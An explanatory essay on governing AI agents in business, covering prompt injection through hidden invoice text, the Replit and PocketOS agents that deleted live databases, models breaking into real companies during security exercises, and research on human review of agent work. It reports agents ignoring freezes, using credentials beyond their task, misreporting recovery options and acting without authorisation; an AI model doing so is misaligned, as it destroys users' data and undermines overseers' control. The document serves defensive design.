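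Permissions limit what a deceived agent can do to what its login allows, though they don't prevent the deception. An agent that reads documents from strangers should therefore not also be able to change bank details. The firm can also split reading and acting between two agents. The first has no tools. It reads the invoice and fills in a form with the supplier's number, the amount and the date, and ordinary software rejects any amount that isn't a number. The second agent works only from the form, so it never reads the hidden sentence in the invoice. The form can still contain a false amount, so the firm still has to compare it with the purchase order.

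The second party in a risky action also should not rely on the same document as the first. If two agents read the same invoice, hidden text in it may influence both. A manager who reads only the agent's memo has a similar problem, because the agent may have followed instructions in the hidden text when writing it.

An agent can also misuse its access without an attacker's involvement. In the two best-known cases of agents deleting live data, nobody was trying to deceive the agent.

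### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells a service that lets people build software by describing what they want to an agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, used it for nine days to build an application. On 18 July 2025 he posted that the agent had deleted the application's live database. SaaStr later put the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records.

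Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes, with eleven warnings in capital letters by SaaStr's count, but it went ahead anyway. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces the agent's admission that it ran a database command without permission during the freeze. According to Fortune (2025), the agent had just seen database searches return no results. It described its reaction as panic, but a model's later explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

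This error destroyed live records because the agent had write access to them. At the time, Replit gave each application a single database for both development and the finished product. SaaStr concedes that it never imagined the two shared a database. The freeze did not stop the agent because it was only an instruction. A separate test database would have confined the damage to sample data, and a lock on the live database would have made the command fail regardless of what the agent had concluded about the freeze.

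The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the project, was impossible, but Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly cites this case and another soon afterwards, in which Google's Gemini command-line agent deleted a user's files. Both agents failed to repair the damage they caused, so Vanlightly argues that firms have to plan for repair when they design an agent system. In particular, someone other than the agent should know how to restore the data.

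Masad called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate databases, easier restoration and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Replit now connects the agent's sessions to a development database, while the published application uses a different one. SaaStr welcomed the changes but did not consider a planning mode an enforceable freeze.

The Stack disputes how serious the incident was, noting that Lemkin did not publish the exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and that "production" is a grand word for a quickly built experiment. Replit's introductory guide also explained that a rollback restores the database. These criticisms of how Lemkin presented and handled the loss are fair, but they don't affect the point about permissions. Masad confirmed that an agent doing development work had deleted data from the live database and that this should never have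 been possible.

### PocketOS, April 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, about thirty hours later, before anyone knew whether the data could be recovered.

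The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found that two credentials didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit in which Railway stores a customer's data. For this it needed an access token, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. It found one in a file unrelated to its task and used it to order the deletion. According to Aquino, the volume had the same name in staging and in production. The whole episode took nine seconds, and the agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

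The agent made at least two errors. It guessed at the effect of an act it had reason to think irreversible, and it used a credential nobody had given it for the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it could also be used to delete any of the company's stored data. The project's written rules prohibited the agent from taking destructive steps unasked, but they did not stop it. Crane concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the systems an agent acts on must enforce the limits.

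A customer who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but a deletion through the API, the channel that programs use, took effect at once without confirmation. The backups visible to PocketOS disappeared along with the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and on Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from its customers, who had no record of the bookings. Crane spent the day helping these customers rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

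Railway later recovered all of the customer's data, as both Abdelwahab and Tom's Hardware report. Accounts that rely on Crane's original post therefore overstate the permanent loss, though not the disruption. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions through the API would also be reversible for 48 hours, so that "a runaway script or an overeager agent" could no longer destroy data with a single command.

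The two companies disagree about how far customers could restrict Railway's tokens. Crane wrote that tokens could not be restricted by action, environment or resource, and that every one was in effect a master key. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that the process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access. Both may be partly right, because those limits govern where a token works, while Crane also wanted to limit what it could do there. A token confined to the live project might still have been able to delete that project's data. Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access, and only the one intended for outside applications comes with detailed permissions for particular actions.

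They also disagree about the backups. Crane quoted Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and argued that a copy stored with the original is not a backup. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps further copies at another site in case of disaster, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. The recovery supports Abdelwahab's claim that the data survived. But Crane's complaint about Railway's response is also justified, because more than thirty hours after the deletion the company could not tell its customer whether recovery was possible.

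### Whether a person could have done the same

Anyone with PocketOS's token could have deleted the database with one command, and a developer working on Lemkin's application could have wiped the shared database. Railway had also seen the danger before. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on its support forum, a customer asked for help after losing a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The customer's request doesn't make clear whether a person or an agent had sent the command, but Railway's system treated both the same way.

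Large losses of this kind also happened before agents. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google deleted the systems of an Australian fund with $124 billion in assets. Google kept copies in more than one region but deleted those too. The fund recovered because it had a backup with another company.

A person with the same access could have done the same damage as the agents, but would probably have been less likely to. Few developers would ignore eleven written warnings, or search unrelated files for a credential and use it on a guess. Abdelwahab argues that people know why they are running a command and understand that "production" means the live business, and that after a mistake they tend to stop and ask for help while agents tend to keep going. Railway has an interest in this explanation because it moves attention from the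 missing safeguard to the agent. Crane, who chose the agent and stored the token, has the opposite interest. Still, the sequence of events isn't in dispute, and it supports Abdelwahab on this point.

How much less likely is unknown, because we can't tell from two widely reported failures how many agents with similar access have caused no trouble, or how often staff delete live data without anyone posting about it. A deployer can act without knowing this, because narrow tokens, separate databases and a period for undoing deletions also protect against careless people, and they cost little compared with losing three months of bookings.

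### When the limit is in the wrong place

These controls depend on the firm setting them up correctly. In 2026, several AI developers found during tests that they or their contractors had set them up incorrectly.

Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises, and later raised the number of incidents from three to four. Meta reported a similar incident in August, and Google did in September. The models' task was to break into the systems of fictional organisations. Anthropic says that its models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that an error by Meta's testing partner gave the model unintended access. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems. According to Xinhua's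 *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), internet access was also left open by mistake, and the fictional company's name overlapped with a real web address.

Google and Anthropic interpret their models' part in the incidents differently. Google says Gemini stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, and does not regard the behaviour as misalignment (a conflict between what a model does and what its developer intends). Anthropic at first called its incidents closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it also faulted the models for discounting evidence that the systems were real and for pursuing their tasks recklessly. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked.

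A good model therefore provides some protection when a limit fails, but not enough. In Anthropic's simulated repeat of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. These rates don't carry over to invoice work, because the task was to attack a system, the models ran without their usual safeguards, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Bad configuration doesn't explain every case, however. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a British government test in which the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it took actions online that they had not authorised.

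Configuration mistakes can also stay hidden for a long time. When specialists at Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of their own tests, they missed an incident from January that came to light only in August. An ordinary firm is less likely to notice that its agent can reach something it shouldn't, because nothing happens until the agent tries.

The firm with the accounts-payable agent could easily make a similar mistake. Suppose it builds a staging copy of its payment system and tells the agent that no money will move, but leaves the copy connected to the bank. The agent's practice payments would then be real, and the firm's assurance would make matters worse by giving the agent less reason to be careful.

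Someone at the firm can test an agent's permissions by logging in with its credentials and attempting what it must not be able to do. They would try to release a one-cent payment to a dummy supplier, change that supplier's bank details, open the payroll files, and reach the live bank connection from the staging copy. The systems should block and record every attempt. The firm should repeat the test whenever it connects the agent to a new system or changes the agent's permissions, since either change can allow access that was blocked in the last test.

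## Supervision by people

Permissions can't stop an agent from making a wrong decision within its limits, such as scheduling payment of a duplicate invoice that is small, comes from a known supplier and matches an open order. Firms rely on supervisors to catch such mistakes by clerks, and people can supervise agents too, an arrangement often called a human in the loop. How well this works depends on how many items people can check, which ones they choose, and how many errors they notice.

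### How much people can check

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls it crucial to establish how many agents an expert can oversee reliably without excessive fatigue. Suppose the firm runs forty copies of its accounts-payable agent, each handling 50 invoices a day. If checking an invoice takes three minutes, one person working eight hours without a break can check 160, the output of about three agents. If the firm gives one manager all forty agents, it is choosing to leave most of their work unread.

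Suppose also that the agents get 1% of invoices wrong, which is 20 a day, and that reviewers notice half of the errors they see. Reviewing every invoice takes 100 hours a day and still misses ten errors. Checking a random 5% takes only five hours a day, but the sample contains one error on average, so reviewers catch about one every two days, or one in 40 of the agents' errors. Both methods take an average of ten hours of checking for each error caught.

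Random samples are much better at revealing a flaw that affects many invoices. If a faulty update makes the agents mishandle 5% of invoices, a sample of 100 will contain about five of them, and the reviewers have a 92% chance of noticing at least one on the first day. But if the flaw affects only one supplier that sends four invoices a day, the reviewers will take about ten working days to find it. These estimates assume that reviewers have an even chance of spotting each faulty invoice in the sample. They may miss a flaw every time if they don't know to look for it.

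### Choosing what to check

A firm can get more from the same five hours through review by risk, which means checking the invoices where a mistake would cost most. These might be the largest invoices, first payments to new suppliers and any invoices with changed bank details. If the 100 largest invoices make up half of the money paid on a typical day, checking them covers half of the money instead of about a twentieth. But other people can learn the rule. A fraudster who discovers that the firm reads every invoice above $5,000 will send two for $4,900, so the firm should keep some random checks.

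Under review by exception, people check only the cases that the agent or a fixed rule marks as doubtful. This can save a lot of work if those cases contain most of the errors. The table compares this method with the others, again assuming 20 errors a day and reviewers who notice half of the errors in the cases they check.

| What people check | Hours a day | Errors among the checked invoices | Errors caught |
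|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 invoices | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| 100 chosen at random | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 100 marked doubtful, containing 30% of the errors | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 100 marked doubtful, containing 60% of the errors | 5 | 12 | 6 |

In the last row, each error caught takes 50 minutes of checking instead of ten hours. But this saving depends on discrimination, which is the agent's tendency to be less confident when it is wrong, and that tendency has to hold for the errors that matter. The agent that misread invoice 3081 as 3001 had no reason for doubt, so under review by exception nobody would have checked that invoice.

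The table probably also makes review by exception look better than it is, because doubtful invoices take longer to check. At ten minutes each, 100 of them take nearly 17 hours. People are also most likely to rely on the agent's recommendation for these invoices, because they tend to rely more on AI advice when a task is harder and less predictable, even where the AI is less accurate. They also check less carefully when they are short of time or have a lot to keep in mind.

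### How well people review

Reviewers may notice fewer than half of the errors, the share assumed above. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, HR managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budgets, as all of them did at least quarterly in their own jobs. They had 20 minutes to review up to five documents in which the researchers had planted mistakes. Those who believed that an AI tool had written the drafts found 41% of the errors, and about three in ten of the passages they marked as wrong were correct. Their average confidence in signing off the documents was still 3.5 on a scale of 1 to 5. If invoice reviewers were no better, reviewing the 5% sample would catch one error in 49 instead of one in 40.

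Managers might do better on their own firm's documents, with more time and with real money at stake. They might also do worse on invoices, because the experiment's documents were full of mistakes and the managers were looking for them. At a 1% error rate, someone who reads 100 invoices a day will see about one error a day. If the agent improves to a 0.1% error rate, the same person will see about one every ten working days.

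It is hard to stay alert in a job like this, and the reviewer may fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The reviewer may accept a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when the manager saw no mention of a duplicate in the agent's memo and didn't look for one.

Frequent requests for approval make this worse. If the harness requires a person to approve each of five steps on every invoice, 2,000 invoices produce 10,000 requests a day, nearly all of them harmless. Even at ten seconds each, they take almost 28 hours to review. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests is likely to start approving them without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. The firm would do better to require a single approval, before the payment, and have the reviewer spend three minutes on it.

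Automation bias probably doesn't explain most of the errors the managers missed. The researchers told a third of them that a human employee had written the same drafts, and these managers were no more accurate than those who believed the drafts came from an AI tool. *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, an article in the HR trade publication HCAMag, reports that only the human employee's work got careful scrutiny, but the two groups' average scores are almost identical in the March 2026 draft of the paper. Most of the missed errors seem to have occurred because it is hard to proofread documents quickly, whoever wrote them. However, one short session can't show whether people become less careful after months of working with an agent that is nearly always right.

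A firm can test its own reviewers as the researchers did, by planting errors. Suppose it adds five false invoices a day to the queue, blocks them from payment and records how many the reviewers reject. This adds 15 minutes of checking a day. After 20 working days the firm has 100 results, enough to estimate the reviewers' catch rate to within about ten percentage points. The planted errors also give the reviewers something to find, which may help them stay alert.

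Asking reviewers how careful they are is a poor way to measure how well they review. At firms that list AI agents on their organisation charts, 66% of managers told Wiles and colleagues that they review AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% at other firms. Yet the managers at firms that list agents were the ones whose reviews got worse when the researchers called the AI an employee.

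### The experiment on AI employees

Three of the study's four authors work at the BCG Henderson Institute, the research arm of Boston Consulting Group. They studied whether people check work differently when they think of an AI agent as a colleague. The detailed results here come from their draft of 13 March 2026, labelled "preliminary". A July version has a new subtitle, *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, and HCAMag reports that its main findings are the same.

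The study began with a survey of 1,261 managers, directors and executives in HR and finance, recruited through a commercial network of experts. Of these, 23% said their employer lists AI agents on its organisation chart, and 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate. More than 60% of respondents had a graduate degree and about 80% used AI tools at least weekly, so they are not typical of all managers. Listing agents on charts was more common in large firms and in technology and financial services.

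The measure of who has agents on the chart is also somewhat rough. It relies on managers' answers to one question, and those who said yes were more likely to agree with nearly every description of their firm's attitude to AI. For example, 51% said their firm presents AI as a teammate, compared with 24% of the others, but 18% said it discourages the use of AI, compared with 9%. Large firms may well have such mixed policies, or some respondents may have been more inclined to tick boxes.

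About a week later, 857 of the managers returned for the experiment. After excluding 44 who failed an attention check, the researchers had 813 to analyse. Everyone in the same field got the same documents, but the researchers randomly gave each manager one of three accounts of where they came from:

- the manager had drafted them with an AI tool that they had recently started using
- ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to the manager and appeared on the organisation chart, had drafted them
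- Alex, a human employee who reported to the manager and appeared on the chart, had drafted them.

These accounts differ in more than the word "employee". In the first, the tool was new and the manager was the author. In the second, ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months and the manager was only the supervisor. Any of these details could therefore explain a difference between the two groups. About a quarter of the managers in the AI-tool group also failed to identify who had supposedly written the drafts, which would tend to hide any effect.

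To score the reviews, the researchers combined two measures. Precision (P) is the share of a manager's flags that point to real errors, and recall (R) is the share of the errors that the manager flags. The combined score, called F1, is

2PR / (P + R)

If a manager flags ten passages in documents with 17 errors, and seven of those flags are correct, the manager has a precision of 70%, a recall of 41% and an F1 of 0.52. Missing errors and marking correct passages as wrong both lower the F1.

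Across all the managers, the label made no significant difference to any main outcome. The average F1 was 0.48 with the AI tool and 0.003 lower with the AI employee. The margin of error for this difference runs from a fall of about 0.04 to a rise of about 0.03, so a large average effect is unlikely, but a small one is possible. Managers were also about equally likely to ask for another review with either label, and took about as much responsibility for the documents.

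The picture changed when the researchers looked separately at managers whose firms already listed agents on their charts.

| Managers at firms that list AI agents | Told "AI tool" | Told "AI employee" | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of review (F1) | 0.44 | 0.37 | −16% |
| Asked for another review when it could cost them | 50% | 72% | +44% |
| Share of responsibility they gave themselves | 51% | 42% | −18% |
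| Share of responsibility they gave the AI system | 19% | 27% | +44% |

Calling the drafter a human employee didn't produce the same pattern. The researchers suggest that managers take the idea of an AI employee seriously only where the firm has made it official. Wiles told HCAMag that people see a tool's mistakes as their own, but "if you were to start calling your spreadsheet Steve", you might decide that Steve had made the mistake. Managers may also assume that their firm wouldn't have given them a bad employee. The experiment didn't test these explanations directly.

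### Whether asking for another review is passing the buck

Rogelberg quotes Kropp as calling the extra requests for review "passing the buck", and they do create work for somebody else. If a second check took three minutes and requests for one rose from 50 to 72 per 100 invoices, the firm would need another 66 minutes of checking for those 100 invoices.

But the experiment's rules suggest a kinder interpretation. Nearly everyone asked for another review when it was free, so the researchers added a version in which managers gained three tickets if they asked for help after catching fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they asked after catching more than half. This rewarded managers for recognising that they had done badly. Managers at firms that list agents had done badly on average, so many of them were right to ask. According to the draft, the AI-employee label made these managers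 about 17 percentage points more likely to choose correctly whether to ask for help.

Part of that rise is automatic, because anyone who usually catches fewer than half of the errors will usually be right to ask for help. A firm should still find out why the first review was weaker, and whether the second reviewer finds what the first one missed. It should not discourage second reviews, because that would leave the errors in place.

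### "18% fewer errors"

Most readers will have seen a simplified account of the study. In the MIT Technology Review article *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, O'Donnell (2026) reported that people caught 18% fewer errors when the work supposedly came from an AI employee, and told readers to expect the same of themselves. On BCG's website, a summary of the Harvard Business Review article by Kropp and colleagues gives the same figure, citing a study of more than 1,200 managers. Neither mentions that the average effect was close to zero, or that the drop occurred only among managers whose firms already listed agents. Rogelberg's report in Fortune also omits both facts, and gives no percentage for the errors.

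The number itself is plausible for that subgroup. The 16% in the draft is the fall in F1, which also counts false alarms. The share of errors that these managers caught fell from 37% to about 30%, a relative fall of about 19%. The reports mislead because they apply a result for about a quarter of the managers to all of them. Among the other three-quarters, the AI-employee label went with a slightly higher F1, by 0.015. Weighting the two groups by their size gives

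0.23 × (−0.069) + 0.77 × 0.015 ≈ −0.004

which is the null result for the whole sample. A manager at a firm without agents on its chart has no reason, on this evidence, to expect any change.

Other accounts are better because they report the overall result. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Krass first says that the differences among the groups were generally too small to be statistically significant, then describes the subgroup. HCAMag also reports that the label barely mattered for most managers.

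Some reports, including Rogelberg's, also go beyond the experiment by saying that participants in the AI-employee group were more worried about being replaced and had less trust in how their firms would use AI. In the March draft, the label had no significant effect on worries about job security. The finding about trust comes from the survey, where managers whose leaders call AI a teammate reported less trust. This correlation doesn't show that the label lowers trust, because leaders who use it may also be cutting jobs or may differ from other leaders in some other way.

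### What the subgroup result can support

The researchers assigned the labels at random, so within the subgroup, the difference between managers who read "AI tool" and those who read "AI employee" comes from the labels, apart from chance. But the researchers didn't randomly choose which firms put agents on their charts, and those firms may differ from others in many other ways. The experiment therefore can't show that adding an agent to the chart would make a firm's managers more sensitive to the label. The researchers checked whether heavy AI use, the technology industry or firm size could explain the pattern, and none of them reproduced it.

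Chance is a bigger concern. If a label has no effect and researchers test ten unrelated subgroups, they have a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level. Researchers can guard against this by naming the subgroup before they see the data. This team registered the experiment in advance (Bedard et al., 2026, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*), but the public part of the registration doesn't mention organisation charts, and the full analysis plan is not public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the team planned this comparison from the start.

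The subgroup's small size is another weakness. The researchers planned for about 260 managers per label, a reasonable number for estimating the average effect. If 23% of them had agents on their charts, the subgroup had only about 60 per label. The label's effect on accuracy differed by 0.084 between the two kinds of firm, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.16. Significant effects found in small samples also tend to be exaggerated, because only large estimates reach significance.

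The evidence is strongest for requests for review, where the difference between the two kinds of firm would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time. The probability is about 3% for accuracy, and the differences in responsibility are significant only at the looser 10% level. All three results are in the direction the researchers' theory predicts, which is encouraging, but they come from the same few managers, so they aren't three independent confirmations.

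BCG's involvement also calls for some caution, because the article by Kropp and colleagues recommends careful integration of agents into workflows, which is work that consultants sell. But the draft reports the null result openly, in both the introduction and the results. The shorter versions, including BCG's own, omit it.

The finding deserves a second experiment, in which the researchers publicly name the subgroup beforehand and recruit several hundred managers from firms that list agents. A single firm would struggle to settle the question. To detect a fall in its reviewers' catch rate from 41% to 34%, it would need about 750 planted errors under each label, which would take 300 working days at five errors a day in total.

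A firm can already decide what to call the agent. The experiment found that the employee label did not significantly improve accuracy, willingness to adopt AI or readiness to learn about it, and that it may do harm at the kind of firm that uses such labels. Removing the agent from the organization chart takes almost no effort and does not change its permissions.

### Responsibility when the colleague is an AI

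A second group of experiments seems to point in the opposite direction. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people hold a human more responsible for a mistake when that human's teammate is an AI. Participants imagined a person processing loans at a bank with either an AI or another person. Something went wrong, such as discrimination against applicants, and the story didn't make clear who was at fault. Participants then rated the responsibility of one human member of the team on a 100-point scale. In some versions they imagined being that person, and in others they judged somebody else.

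| Study | Participants | Whose responsibility | Human teammate | AI teammate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Own | 40.8 | 47.8 | +7.0 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in both versions | Another person's | 51.4 | 65.6 | +14.2 |
| 2, minor harm | as above | Another person's | 53.8 | 65.0 | +11.1 |
| 3 | 296 | Own | 48.5 | 58.9 | +10.4 |
| 4 | 601 in both versions | Another person's | 55.1 | 64.1 | +9.0 |
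| 4 | as above | Own | 45.3 | 55.6 | +10.3 |

The two largest effects concern other people. Participants assigned themselves 7 to 10 points more responsibility. The researchers had expected self-protection to work against this increase, but the increase appeared even among participants whose part in the story gave them no particular reason to feel at fault.

Nyilasy and colleagues favour the explanation that people see an AI as less autonomous. If it works within limits that others have set, the human seems to be the one who could have questioned or overruled it. The second study supports this, and later studies found no support for two alternatives, that AI threatens people's sense of their own worth or that people think it lacks a mind. The researchers didn't register the studies in advance, but they made the data public, and the effect appeared in all four studies.

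These results and those of Wiles and colleagues can both be true. Nyilasy and colleagues compare an AI with a human colleague, while Wiles and colleagues compare an AI described as an employee with one described as a tool. Suppose a manager would take 50 points of responsibility for a human's draft, 57 for an AI employee's and 60 for an AI tool's. This manager takes more responsibility for an AI's draft than for a human's, but less when the AI is described as an employee than when it is described as a tool.

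The tasks also differ. The managers reviewed actual documents and then divided responsibility among themselves, their team, the AI and the firm's leaders, when no harm had occurred. The Melbourne participants judged an imagined case in which harm had already occurred. People may accept more of the blame in an imagined case because doing so has no consequences for them.

Some managers in the experiment believed that a human employee had written the drafts, which allows a closer comparison. At firms without agents on their charts, managers took about four points more responsibility for an AI employee's work than for a human's. The Melbourne studies found a difference in the same direction, but this one is small enough that it could be chance. At firms with agents on their charts, managers took an estimated six points less responsibility for the AI employee's work. If that reversal is real,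 the Melbourne result may not hold in the firms that have gone furthest in treating agents as staff. The evidence for the reversal is weak, for the same reasons as the subgroup's other results.

Neither group of researchers shows that feeling responsible makes someone a better reviewer. In the subgroup, people felt less responsible and were also less accurate, but one need not have caused the other. A firm that wants fewer wrong payments should measure the errors its reviewers catch rather than how responsible they feel.

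### What a reviewer needs

The Melbourne results suggest a risk for the people who approve an agent's work. If the accounts-payable agent recommends a payment to an impostor and a manager approves it, colleagues may blame the manager more than if a clerk had recommended it. That seems unfair if the manager had fifteen seconds to decide.

*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper about using agents in small and medium-sized companies, warns against making employees "liability buffers" for badly designed systems. It argues that anyone reviewing an agent's output needs time, criteria, access to the evidence, training, and the authority to reject or correct the work. Without these, the reviewer is "formally responsible but practically powerless". Having them may not be enough for a reviewer to properly answer for an agent's decision, but the review is unlikely to work without them.

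People reviewing the accounts-payable agent's work need a daily quota that allows three minutes per invoice, and more for doubtful ones. Their criteria should include, for example, the largest acceptable difference from the purchase order. They need to see the original invoice and the supplier's payment history as well as the agent's memo, since the memo repeats whatever the agent misread. They also need training, because reviewers at BNY sent back correct responses out of habit. The training should include examples of the agent's typical mistakes, which may be unlike a clerk's.

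A firm can easily give reviewers formal authority to reject invoices and then undermine it. If the firm judges reviewers by how many invoices they clear, each rejection counts against them, so it makes sense for them to approve everything. The firm could instead judge them by the share of planted errors they catch, but it would also have to count the correct invoices they hold up, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

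## Whether an agent can answer for its work

If a reviewer approves a bad payment, the firm can ask them to explain the decision and discipline them if the explanation is poor. It is less clear what it would mean to do the same to the agent that recommended the payment. Firms often promise "accountability" for their agents, but the word can mean anything from honesty to good record-keeping.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, an auditor or a court. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Without possible consequences, Bovens argues, the actor is only supplying information. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity,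 and they can be rewards. Bovens was writing about the European Union, but the definition suits a firm equally well.

This definition excludes some things that firms call accountability. Publishing an agent's error rate is transparency, which doesn't require anyone in particular to examine the figures. A spending cap is a form of control, but nobody has to explain anything when the payment system enforces it. A firm can therefore tightly control an agent without making it accountable.

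### The agent as the actor

An AI agent meets part of the definition. It can describe its work in more detail than a clerk could and answer questions at any hour, and a manager can judge the results. But it is doubtful that an agent can justify what it did. *AI and Responsibility* (Kiener, 2024) distinguishes answering for one's conduct from reporting on it. People who answer for an action give their reasons for it and say what good they saw in it, while an eyewitness only describes what happened.

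Suppose a manager asks the accounts-payable agent on Friday why it cleared an invoice on Monday. If the agent starts afresh for each invoice, it has no memory of Monday. It can read the log and write a plausible account, but so could anyone else with access to it. Even an agent with stored notes produces its explanation in a new run of the model, so the explanation may not match what led to the earlier action. The same applies to the confessions after the Replit and PocketOS deletions.

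The firm can also restrict the agent, rewrite its instructions or replace it. These steps change what happens next, but they are consequences for the agent only in a weak sense unless the prospect of them affects its behavior beforehand.

### What pay, promotion and dismissal do

In economics, an "agent" is someone who acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal. A clerk is an agent of the firm, and a chief executive is an agent of the shareholders. The agent's interests differ from the principal's, and the principal can't see everything the agent does. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) analysed the resulting costs. According to the summary of their definition in TheoryHub's *agency costs*, these are what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on bonding (giving guarantees of good conduct), and the loss that remains because their interests still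 diverge. For a clerk, monitoring includes audits, and a professional qualification works as a bond because the clerk would lose it after a fraud.

Incentives bring the clerk's interests closer to the firm's. A bonus for accuracy rewards care this year. Promotion rewards it over a career, including care over work that nobody checked at the time. Reputation carries the clerk's record to other employers, and the threat of dismissal puts future wages at risk. If a clerk could gain an amount g from a false invoice, would lose L if caught, and has a probability q of being caught, honesty pays when

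qL > g

Suppose a clerk could steal $5,000, audits would catch the theft one time in five, and dismissal would cost the clerk $60,000. The expected loss is $12,000, which is more than the $5,000 gain. The audits therefore deter any clerk who reasons this way, even though they would miss most thefts.

An agent has no wages to lose, so auditing one invoice in five finds errors only in that fifth and does not deter errors in the rest. A firm that audits agents at the rate it used for clerks therefore gets less protection, unless it uses the findings to change the agent.

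In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, examines how far this theory, and the law that governs people who act for others, apply to AI. Kolt finds that the problems they describe apply better than the solutions they offer. An AI agent may have information that its user lacks, interpret its instructions too broadly, delegate work to other agents, or serve somebody else's interests. For example, a vendor that charges for each invoice cleared has a reason to design its agent to clear doubtful invoices instead of holding them, and the deployer might never find out.

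The usual solutions are incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt doubts that fines or a damaged reputation would deter software that doesn't value money or standing. Designing an agent to care about its own money would create the conflicts of interest that the law tries to prevent, and an agent that valued its freedom might resist being switched off. Monitoring is expensive when agents work fast, and it detects problems but doesn't prevent them.

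Kolt also argues that incentives often address the wrong problem, because human agents frequently cause harm through disloyalty, while AI agents often cause it because they can't do the task. The agent that misread invoice 3081 as 3001 is an example, since a bonus would not have helped it read the scan. But the distinction is less neat than it looked in early 2025. Anthropic investigated its models' break-ins during security tests and blamed reckless pursuit of the task, which is neither incompetence nor disloyalty for personal gain.

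*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) objects that work of this kind relies on common law and leaves out civil-law and other legal systems. That limits what Kolt's article can establish about legal duties but hardly affects the economic argument, because software doesn't earn a salary under any legal system.

Other researchers are more optimistic about incentives. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) points out that developers train AI agents to optimise objectives, so the economist's model of a self-interested maximiser may fit agents better than it fits people. However, that training happens before a firm deploys the agent, and promising the agent a bonus doesn't retrain it. The paper proposes both incentive schemes and limits on what agents can do. A deployer can impose limits, such as permissions, immediately, but an incentive scheme works only if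 the agent's behaviour responds to it.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes a design for long-lived agents that would respond to incentives, but does not claim that an agent wants tenure or feels loyalty. Its experiment on two real models used 60 tasks, with one run per condition and no payments, which is too little evidence for a firm to rely on deterrence.

### Correction instead of deterrence

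Deterrence may be unnecessary if people can change an agent's behaviour directly. A developer can train a model to avoid an error, a deployer can correct the agent's instructions, and either can withdraw an agent that performs badly. For known errors, direct correction can work better than discipline because one correction can be applied to every copy of the agent.

The party that suffers from an agent's error often can't make the most effective correction. A deployer usually rents the model and can't retrain it, though it can change the agent's instructions, stored notes, tools and permissions. The developer can retrain the model but may never hear about an error at one firm, such as a double payment. Replacing the agent doesn't help much if the new one runs on the same model.

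An agent may also fail to carry a lesson over from one task to the next. A clerk who learns that one supplier's reminders look like new invoices will probably watch for the same problem with other suppliers, but an agent with a note about the first supplier may apply it only to that supplier.

Deterrence also covers situations that nobody foresaw. A clerk who fears dismissal has a reason to be careful with an odd request even if no rule mentions it, while a corrected instruction to an agent covers only the cases its writer thought of. Training can make a model cautious in general, but the deployer then relies on the developer for that caution and has no equivalent means of its own.

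The deployer can still give incentives to the vendor, which wants to keep the contract. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that pressure on people and companies won't be enough, because agents will pursue goals in ways their principals can't predict. In this view, the law will have to give incentives to the agents themselves, which requires a way to identify separate agents with stable, coherent goals.

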